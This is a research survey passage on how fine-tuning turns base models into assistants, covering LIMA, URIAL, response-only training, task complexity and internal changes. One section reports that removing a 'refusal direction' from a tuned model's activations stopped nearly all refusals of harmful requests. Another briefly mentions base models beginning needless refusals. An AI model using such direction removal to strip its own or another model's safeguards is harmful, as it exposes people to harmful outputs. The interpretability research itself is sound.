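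But the method overstates how similarly the two models behave when each writes on its own. After every disagreement, the base model continues from the tuned model's text instead of its own, just as the calculation of loss always supplies the real preceding text. If the disagreements were spread evenly, with the models' first choices matching 77.7% of the time, a base model writing alone with greedy decoding would match an average of only 3.5 tokens before diverging. It would reproduce the first 20 tokens of the tuned model's answer about 0.6% of the time. The real figures would probably be lower because disagreements are more common at the start. Diverging need not make the answer worse, as it may simply begin with "Hello" instead of "Thank".

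Some words that look stylistic also determine the content of a reply. When a user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat began its reply with "I cannot" and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. Its base model, given a few sample conversations in the prompt, offered ten plot twists. After "I cannot", a base model can probably predict much of the refusal that follows. The token comparison could then count most of the chat model's reply as unshifted, even though the two models gave entirely different replies.

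A single word can also make an answer false. Asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, Mistral Instruct, which was tuned with SFT alone, answered "No". Its base model, again given sample conversations, correctly named Meta. Lin and colleagues present this as a case of SFT making a model forget something it knew. In the token comparison, "No" would count as one position in the answer.

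Training that is meant to add knowledge can shift just as few tokens. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same three categories to continued pretraining, in which a model trains on more text, usually from a new field. Ordinary training of the whole model shifted 5.6% of tokens in one case and 4.4% in another, close to the 5% to 7% in Lin and colleagues' three pairs. A small share of shifted tokens therefore does not, alone, show that training changed only style.

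The strongest evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who tested what the changed tokens do. They let the base model solve AIME problems but measured the divergence between it and the reinforcement-learning version at every step. Wherever the divergence passed a threshold, they took the next token from the trained version, then let the base model continue. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained version's answers. The table counts only insertions that changed the token:

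| Model writing most of the answer | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Changing 7.8% of the tokens, the same share shifted in Llama 2 Chat, raised the base model's accuracy more than fivefold. The inserted base-model tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, but inserting enough of them ruined the solution. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more insertions, so the gains did not depend on a single word.

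The researchers had to run both models at every step to find the 38 tokens, so the method can't be used without the trained model. The result supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the base model could carry out most of each solution once a few of the choices had been made for it. But making those choices well is a large part of being able to solve the problem, so calling the change one of style would be misleading.

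Meng and colleagues also found that the list of affected words is not very informative. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the models agreed closely at most of the places where it appeared. Divergence depends on the role a word plays at a particular point in the answer.

Their results also show that the ranking method's count of shifted tokens can leave out many of the choices that raise a model's accuracy. At positions with a high divergence, the reinforcement-learning version's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Under Lin and colleagues' categories, most of these positions would count as marginal or even unshifted.

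The ranking method also misses changes in confidence. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.35 and the tuned model gives the same token 0.95, the method counts the position as unshifted, even though sampling from the base model would produce much more varied answers. SFT can therefore greatly reduce variety even where almost every token keeps its rank.

The insertion experiments used reinforcement learning and mathematics problems, so they do not show how much the tokens that SFT shifts contribute to following instructions. Researchers could test this directly with the same procedure by letting a base model answer IFEval prompts, inserting the SFT model's tokens only at the shifted positions, and counting how many more instructions the answers follow.

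## How little is needed to turn a base model into an assistant

If changing a few tokens can make a large difference to an answer, a small intervention might be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Researchers have made base models answer requests much more often by using a thousand training examples, a fixed prompt, training on responses without the requests, or a set of hand-written rules. But scores on mathematics and detailed instructions keep rising with more training, so how much is needed depends on how good the assistant has to be.

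### LIMA's thousand examples

In the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to it, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (SFT and any later training that makes the model helpful) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to teach this.

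The 1,000 training examples for the 65-billion-parameter LIMA model came to about 750,000 tokens. Olmo 3's direct-answer SFT stage used about 4,500 times as many tokens. Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

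Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of the leading chat models of April 2023:

| Compared with | LIMA's response was equal or better |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% |

These figures include ties, and workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of comparisons. A comparison with Alpaca is better evidence of how much data SFT needs, because both models started from the same base model. The team fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA 65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and workers tended to prefer LIMA's responses.

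The quality and variety of the examples seem to have mattered more than their number. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade ChatGPT gave the model's responses by half a point on the six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not raise it further. Adding only 30 multi-turn conversations to the training examples raised the share of excellent replies in such conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%.

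Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. For example, it responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent. A more basic problem is that the hypothesis rests on ratings of whole responses. The research on imitating ChatGPT showed that raters can mistake a confident style for knowledge, so these ratings can't establish how much LIMA knew or how well it reasoned.

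### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues got similar results without changing any weights. They put a fixed 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, before every request to a base model. It contains general rules for a helpful and harmless assistant, followed by three sample requests with responses. The responses typically restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list and end with a short summary. In one sample, the user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the response explains the ethical problem and suggests better options.

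GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses to 1,000 prompts on six qualities, on a scale of 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model, URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions of two of the three models. However, three of the six qualities were clarity, depth and engagement, which well-styled examples can improve without making the content more accurate. Lin and colleagues also caution that tuning may still be needed for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

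URIAL did less well in a later test by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores the response to a request and then the response to a follow-up, each out of 10. Across nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, the tuned version always had the higher average. Five of the nine show the pattern:

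| Model | First response, URIAL | First response, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions only on first responses from Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both in the original study. It did worst on follow-ups, probably because its examples don't contain any. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

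Much of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first responses with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This fits the results on hyperfitting, where much of the base models' weakness under greedy decoding was repetition. URIAL did make the model less sensitive to decoding settings, as tuning does.

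Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the three examples separately. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.94 when given only the sample responses, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with complete examples. It scored 5.90 with only the requests, below the 6.52 it scored with no examples, and 5.04 when each response was paired with the wrong request. With only three examples, the benefit came mainly from showing the model what a good response looks like. With six, adding the matching requests to the responses also helped, raising the score from 7.02 to 7.43.

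### Training on responses alone

Fine-tuning works in a similar way. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses but replaced every request with an empty string. The models therefore learned what good responses look like without seeing the requests they answered. The researchers compared these models with versions tuned on the complete examples, using AlpacaEval adjusted for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

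The response-only version of Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo 7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses begin by restating the request. These restatements might have helped the models learn the connection between requests and responses, but removing most of them left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment and also concludes that the ability to process requests comes from pretraining.

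To explain the result, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models can already match responses to requests. They gave each model a request and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to a good response to a different request. The base version of Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. However, the base model assigns a higher probability to other kinds of text than to either response.

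Suppose that after a certain question, a base model gives a probability of 8% to good answers, 2% to answers that belong to other questions, and 90% to text that isn't an answer, such as another question. Training on responses alone, without the questions, makes everything that looks like an answer more probable. If it makes both kinds of answer 50 times more probable relative to the rest, the probabilities become 68%, 17% and 15%. The model now usually gives a good answer, although the responses it was trained on weren't paired with questions.

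### Narrow tasks and hand-written rules

Even the responses don't have to resemble those of a general assistant. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on single tasks, using at most 1,000 examples of each, and tested them on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests. These are the win rates against the models tuned on LIMA's complete examples:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
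| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA's responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |

A model fine-tuned only on mathematics problems answers a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose, though it often adds the four hash signs and number that end every solution in its training data. Models fine-tuned on chess were the exception, responding to nearly everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect this is partly because so many games begin with the same few moves. The other results mean that a model fine-tuned for one narrow job may behave like a general chatbot when users ask for something else, so it needs the same safety tests as one.

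The researchers then replaced training with three rules. At each step, a program multiplies the base model's probability for every token by a factor based on the rules, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

- Ending the response becomes more probable as the response gets longer.
- Fifteen tokens get the same adjustment at every step. For example, "I" and "We" become less probable because the base model often used them to begin needless refusals.
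- Tokens that have already appeared in the response become less probable.

None of these rules depends on the request. Together they raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, and removing any one of them cut it to between 10% and 16%. The token comparisons had shown that tuning changes the first choice of token at a minority of positions. These results show that a simple procedure can partly determine which positions to change.

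A model that wins 24% of comparisons in these experiments is still not a good assistant, because the opponent was only a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples. Part of the gain also probably comes from stopping the base model from repeating itself, since all the models used greedy decoding and two of the three rules make responses shorter or less repetitive.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

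A thousand examples, a prompt and a set of rules are hard to compare directly. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compare them by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length.

They first define a task as a set of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. Task complexity is then the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. If the program can use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes:

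C(T at score δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when given θ

The weights don't count towards the program's length. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short program with one.

Each kind of intervention becomes a Python script with some stored data:

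| Intervention | What the program does | Stored data | Script length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | Unpacks the examples, fine-tunes the model and answers | Compressed examples | 2,832 bits |
| Adapter (LoRA) | Adds a small set of trained weights to the model and answers | 16 bits for each added weight | 8,376 bits |
| Prompt | Unpacks the prompt, puts it before the question and answers | Compressed prompt | 3,704 bits |

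The compression uses the language model itself. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, so the compressed size of a text is its total next-token loss in bits. A 200-token example with an average loss of 0.6 nats per token takes up about 173 bits, or 22 bytes. Examples the model already predicts well add little to the length of the program. An adapter with a million weights takes up 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, although another version of the method saves space by storing some weights less precisely.

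The researchers tried many programs of each kind on SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, and recorded the best score at each length. Prompts were usually best among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest.

Very short programs could raise some scores a great deal. Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The script must take up at least 2,832 of those bits, which leaves at most about 190 bytes for the examples or prompt. A program of similar length raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

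Top scores on IFEval took far more information, on the order of 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte. That is thousands of times longer than the GSM8K program, but the two figures answer different questions, because 72.2% was not the best score on GSM8K. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 allow a fairer comparison:

| Test | Best score, starting from an untrained network | Best score, starting from the pretrained model | Program length for the pretrained model's best score |
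| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% | 5 million bits |
| IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% | 25 million bits |

The untrained network does surprisingly well on IFEval, probably because a program can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas, without understanding the request. Even so, adaptation can't replace pretraining.

The final post-trained models did better still, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved their scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. But the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 had included training data for these same tests, GSM8K and IFEval, in post-training. The pretrained checkpoints also date from before mid-training, which used mathematics and instruction data, so SFT alone does not explain the drop in program length.

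All these lengths are upper bounds. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so a shorter one that does equally well may exist. The measure also leaves out the computation needed to find the program and the time it takes to run. The researchers can't estimate how long a program would have to be without any pretrained model, so they can't calculate how much information pretraining contributed.

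### Scores that keep rising

Critics have taken the hypothesis to mean that a model's performance should level off after a few examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports that it doesn't. Scores on several tasks followed a power law, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task:

score = a × D^(1/b)

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. The fitted curves give these scores for the same model on three tests:

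| Test and fine-tuning data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, similar mathematics problems | 35.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 |
| IFEval, requests with many constraints | 45.7 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| IFEval, ordinary requests | 38.5 | 42.9 | 46.3 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs), coding problems | 33.0 | 36.4 | 39.0 |

The gains are largest for mathematics and for IFEval when the training requests contain constraints like those in the test, but they still shrink with each added example. In a later summary of this research, lead author Raghavendra describes further SFT as useful but expensive for the marginal improvement it brings. Scores also can't follow a power law indefinitely, because the maximum is 100.

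Another experiment in the same paper shows how LIMA's evaluation method could miss such gains. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to these problems using LIMA's instructions for judges, it rated the LIMA version better 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version better 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o rated the more accurate model better on questions that require combining two facts, so the problem doesn't affect every task.

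The paper also challenges the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on one question about each. They then asked new questions that required combining the event with another fact, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. For a version first trained on multi-step questions about older facts, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%. SFT can therefore add facts that a model can use, although Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts can increase errors elsewhere.

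### What the output layer can't do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the hypothesis by training only a model's output layer. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and its output layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze the inner layers of Llama 2 and trained the output layer to match Llama 2 Chat's predictions. They describe whatever this training can reproduce as superficial, because it changes how the model selects words but not how it processes the text.

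| Model | GSM8K | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B, chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B, chat version | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

On average, the new output layer reproduced 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics, 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA and all of their gain in safety. In one bakery problem, the modified model set out every step correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the output layer can supply the structure of an answer, but that accurate calculation depends on the inner layers.

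Training only the output layer can still be a large change. In Llama 2 7B, that layer has about 131 million weights, which would take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced longer programs and lower GSM8K scores than their best alternatives. They also see no reason to count an ability as already present only if changing the output layer alone can bring it out. For example, a short prompt can affect every layer and still contain very little information.

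### Naming a target score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to the evidence of rising scores by arguing that the hypothesis must specify a target score, because a slightly higher score can require a much longer program. The largest Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, but reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many. Even the longest programs did not improve substantially on that score. The adaptation could therefore be called superficial if the target is 70%, but not if it is 90%.

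This resolves much of the disagreement, but it also weakens the original claim. LIMA's hypothesis was about where almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from. The new version is that short programs can achieve high scores on many tasks, without specifying how short or how high. The researchers deliberately avoid choosing a cutoff because they see no principled way to do so, but no experiment can refute the hypothesis until someone specifies both the program length and the score.

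### Instruction data in pretraining

A small intervention may also seem powerful because many recent base models have already learned from conversations and instruction data. Such a model may need only a prompt or 1,000 examples to behave like an assistant.

To test whether the effect depends on instruction data in pretraining, Hewitt and colleagues included the February 2024 version of OLMo 7B, whose developers had not intentionally added any. Training on responses alone worked about as well for OLMo as for Llama 2, whose pretraining data is not public, so the effect does not require deliberately added instruction data. OLMo had still seen the questions and answers that occur naturally on the web, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen without them.

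Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, took the opposite approach and pretrained models only on instructions and answers. They turned real questions and requests from chat logs, forums and search engines into about 18 million templates, such as "Compare and contrast [one thing] and [another]". For each web document, software found matching templates and filled them in, and a small language model wrote the answers. At least 80% of each answer had to consist of excerpts from the document. A judge model then removed the weaker pairs. The process generated about a billion instructions from a large web corpus.

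The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of either these pairs or the original documents. At test time, both kinds of model received prompts with the headings "Instruction" and "Answer".

| Test | Trained on documents | Trained on instruction pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MixEval (mostly factual and academic questions) | 24.0% | 33.0% |
| MT-Bench-101 (open-ended requests, out of 10) | 3.5 | 3.9 |
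| AlpacaEval, head-to-head wins | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The comparison favors the second model, because its training text had the same format as the tests and the first model never went through SFT. Fine-tuning both might narrow the gap. A tuned Llama model also produced the examples that taught the smaller models to write the instruction pairs, so the pairs contain some of what other models learned in their own tuning.

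Patel and colleagues chose not to report perplexity, and they acknowledge that the model trained on documents would probably score better on it. If so, a developer who compared the two models by their loss on web pages would pick the one that answers requests less well.

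## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

A base model fine-tuned on a thousand examples can answer requests on subjects that none of the examples cover. This is possible because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one response more probable also changes its predictions for other prompts. The update starts at the network's output, where some tokens affect it far more than others.

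### How hard each token pushes

The last step in the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the recorded next token, the loss is:

−ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss for a recorded token y is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the network's score for token j. As a score zᵢ rises, the second term rises at a rate of exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ, the probability of token i. The first term falls at a rate of 1 if i is the recorded token and otherwise stays the same. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is therefore p_y − 1 for the recorded token and pᵢ for every other token. Training moves the scores against this gradient, so it raises the recorded token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's current probability.

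| Probability of the recorded token | Loss, in nats | Upward push on its score | Total downward push on the other scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A token with probability 0.05 gets 19 times the push of a token with probability 0.95. If a 200-token response has 190 tokens at 0.95 and ten at 0.05, those ten account for half of the total push. Real responses can be similarly uneven. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B already had a loss below 0.1 on more than half of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

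Training lowers a token's score most when the model would otherwise have written that token. Suppose the recorded answer begins with "The", but the base model gives "What" a probability of 0.80. Training then lowers the score of "What" 16 times as much as that of another incorrect token with a probability of 0.05.

### How one example affects another prompt

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how this push reaches other prompts. Let G be the gradient on a training example u, and let Jᵤ be a table of how much each score on that example responds to each weight. With a learning rate of η, one training step changes the weights by −η JᵤᵀG. If Jₒ is the same kind of table for another prompt o, the scores on that prompt change by approximately −η JₒJᵤᵀG. Writing K for JₒJᵤᵀ, the change in the log-probabilities is:

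Δ ln p(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G gives the direction and size of the push. K, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly the two prompts are linked through the weights. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. It does this by subtracting the probability-weighted average change, because raising every score equally doesn't change the probabilities.

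For example, suppose a base model can continue each of two prompts with either an answer or another question, and gives the answer a probability of 0.1 in both cases. It is then trained on an answer to the first prompt. If η and K are both 1 for that prompt, the answer's score rises by 0.9 and the question's score falls by 0.9, so the answer's probability rises to 0.40. If K is half as large between the two prompts, the probability of an answer to the second rises to 0.21, even though the model was never trained on the second prompt.

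Varied examples push the model toward different content, such as "Paris" in one response and "flour" in another. But nearly all of them push it toward answering rather than asking another question, so that effect accumulates. Even if K between each training prompt and a new one were only 0.01, 200 pushes of the original size would raise the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.80. In practice the pushes would shrink as the model learned. This is a plausible reason why Hewitt and colleagues' models learned to answer general requests from mathematics problems alone.

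The formula describes a single small step. To apply it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* offers some support for this by showing that when a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a kernel of this kind. However, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves between stages of learning, and they confirmed this in a toy model.

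### What happens to responses outside the training data

Ren and Sutherland tested their account by fine-tuning Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples for several epochs. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the models assigned to several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

| Response | Change in probability during SFT |
| --- | --- |
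| The recorded response | Rises throughout |
| A paraphrase of it, a worse response to the same prompt or an unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The recorded response to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| The recorded response with its words shuffled, or a string of random words | Falls throughout |

At first, training on the recorded response also raises the probability of similar text. This effect weakens as the recorded response becomes more probable. Because probabilities must add up to 1, further increases in the recorded response's probability then lower the probability of the alternatives, including good paraphrases. This is the same over-confidence that can raise held-out loss while answers improve.

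The third row fits the earlier suggestion that SFT causes some false answers by leading a model to give newly learned answers to the wrong questions. But the log-probabilities of these complete responses stayed below −100 nats, so the experiment shows only the direction of the change, not how often users would see such mistakes.

Similarity inside the network doesn't always match similarity in meaning. Training on one response written by ChatGPT made other ChatGPT responses more probable, even when their content was unrelated. This fits the earlier finding that models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its style much more easily than its knowledge.

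The output gradient also helps explain why preference tuning reduces variety. DPO lowers the probability of the worse response in each pair. Lowering a token's probability reverses the signs in the gradient, so every other token's score rises in proportion to that token's current probability, and the most probable one gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their experiments, the average log-probability of the models' own top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while nearly all the other tracked responses became less probable.

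### Which layers change

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states (the lists of numbers each layer passes on for every token) of base models and their SFT versions. It uses Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, because SFT-only versions of these models were available.

One measure, centered kernel alignment, compares which inputs two models represent similarly, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Between the base and tuned versions of the largest OLMo 2, it stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average hidden state also shifted much more in the last few layers than in earlier ones. Part of this difference may reflect scale, since hidden states are much larger near the output in both base and tuned models.

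The weights changed most near the output too. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on another dataset, its attention weights changed roughly twice as much in the last layer as in the early layers.

They then divided each model into five equal blocks of layers and trained LoRA adapters in only some of them, keeping the number of added weights nearly constant. These are the scores on GSM8K:

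| OLMo 2 model | All layers | Best result from middle blocks | A block at one end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 19% | Not stated | 13.5% (nearest the output) |
| 7B | 28% | 37.5% | Not stated |
| 13B | 27% | 30% | 22% (nearest the input) |
| 32B | 29% | 32% | 25% (nearest the input) |

Adapters in the middle layers worked best, even though the weights normally change most near the output. For example, on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text, the 13B model scored 47.7% with adapters in the fifth of ten blocks and 38.2% with adapters in the last. The advantage over training all layers is less certain, because the researchers picked the best of several arrangements by test score, so a difference of 3 points could be partly luck. The 32B model also scored lower than the 7B one, which suggests that the training or the scoring failed to show what the larger models could do.

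Swapping layers between the base and SFT models gave much weaker evidence. On MMLU, replacing the first or last fifth of the 13B base model's layers with their tuned versions lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and MMLU tests knowledge rather than instruction following.

A larger study also points to the middle layers. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models from 12 base models. Again, the weights changed most near the output, but the size of the change about 60% of the way through the network correlated most closely with gains in accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that the middle layers caused the gains.

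### Facts, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for particular kinds of information inside base models, SFT models and fully tuned models. To locate facts, they asked a model whether a false statement was true, such as one placing Seattle in France. They then replaced one of the model's hidden states with the corresponding one from a true statement placing Paris in France. If this moved the answer toward "TRUE", that position in the network helped carry the fact.

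The important positions were almost the same before and after SFT. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the maps from before and after was at least 0.979 on all seven sets of statements, although the researchers had set the weaker effects to zero, which hides small differences. What the model stored at those positions changed more. Copying a hidden state from the base model into a tuned model nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned models could still use the base model's way of representing a fact, but they had also developed new ways that the base model could not use.

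SFT seems to largely preserve how a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. Du and colleagues computed a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted true from false statements in the SFT model about as accurately as one built from the SFT model's own direction, with differences of at most 2.2 percentage points. The tuned model still may not always say what it represents as true.

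Refusal changed much more. The Llama base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and its SFT version refused 99%. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing harmful and harmless requests. They then removed it to try to stop refusals, or added it to cause them. These are the shares of requests that the tuned models refused:

| Model and request | Unchanged | Using its own direction | Using the base model's direction |
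| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model, harmful, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| SFT model, harmless, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Fully tuned model, harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Fully tuned model, harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction could make the SFT model refuse harmless requests, but removing it did not stop the SFT model from refusing harmful ones. Even removing the SFT model's own direction left most of its refusals in place, so a single direction captures only part of what SFT added.

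Refusal also stands out in an experiment with training data. The forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on 1% of its reasoning SFT data after filtering out examples of particular behaviors, such as bold formatting. Filtering reduced most of these behaviors less than expected, which the post links to the remaining examples shifting the model into an assistant-like mode. Refusal was the main exception, and it may depend more on examples that specifically demonstrate it.

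Du and colleagues could not explain the change in confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first, much as temperature does. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the difference must have another cause. They did not study instruction following itself because they found it hard to define precisely enough to measure inside a network.

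### Old abilities under a thin layer

Earlier experiments had suggested that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models on simple tasks with known rules. One model learned mainly to count how often the letter "a" appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" in strings that always had one more "b" than "a", so the easiest solution was to keep counting "a" and add one.

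Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model that counted "a"s to count "b"s instead, and it then did badly at counting "a"s. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count "a"s again, and its counts of "b"s got worse. A simple classifier could also still predict the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small addition that fine-tuning makes while leaving the original ability in place.

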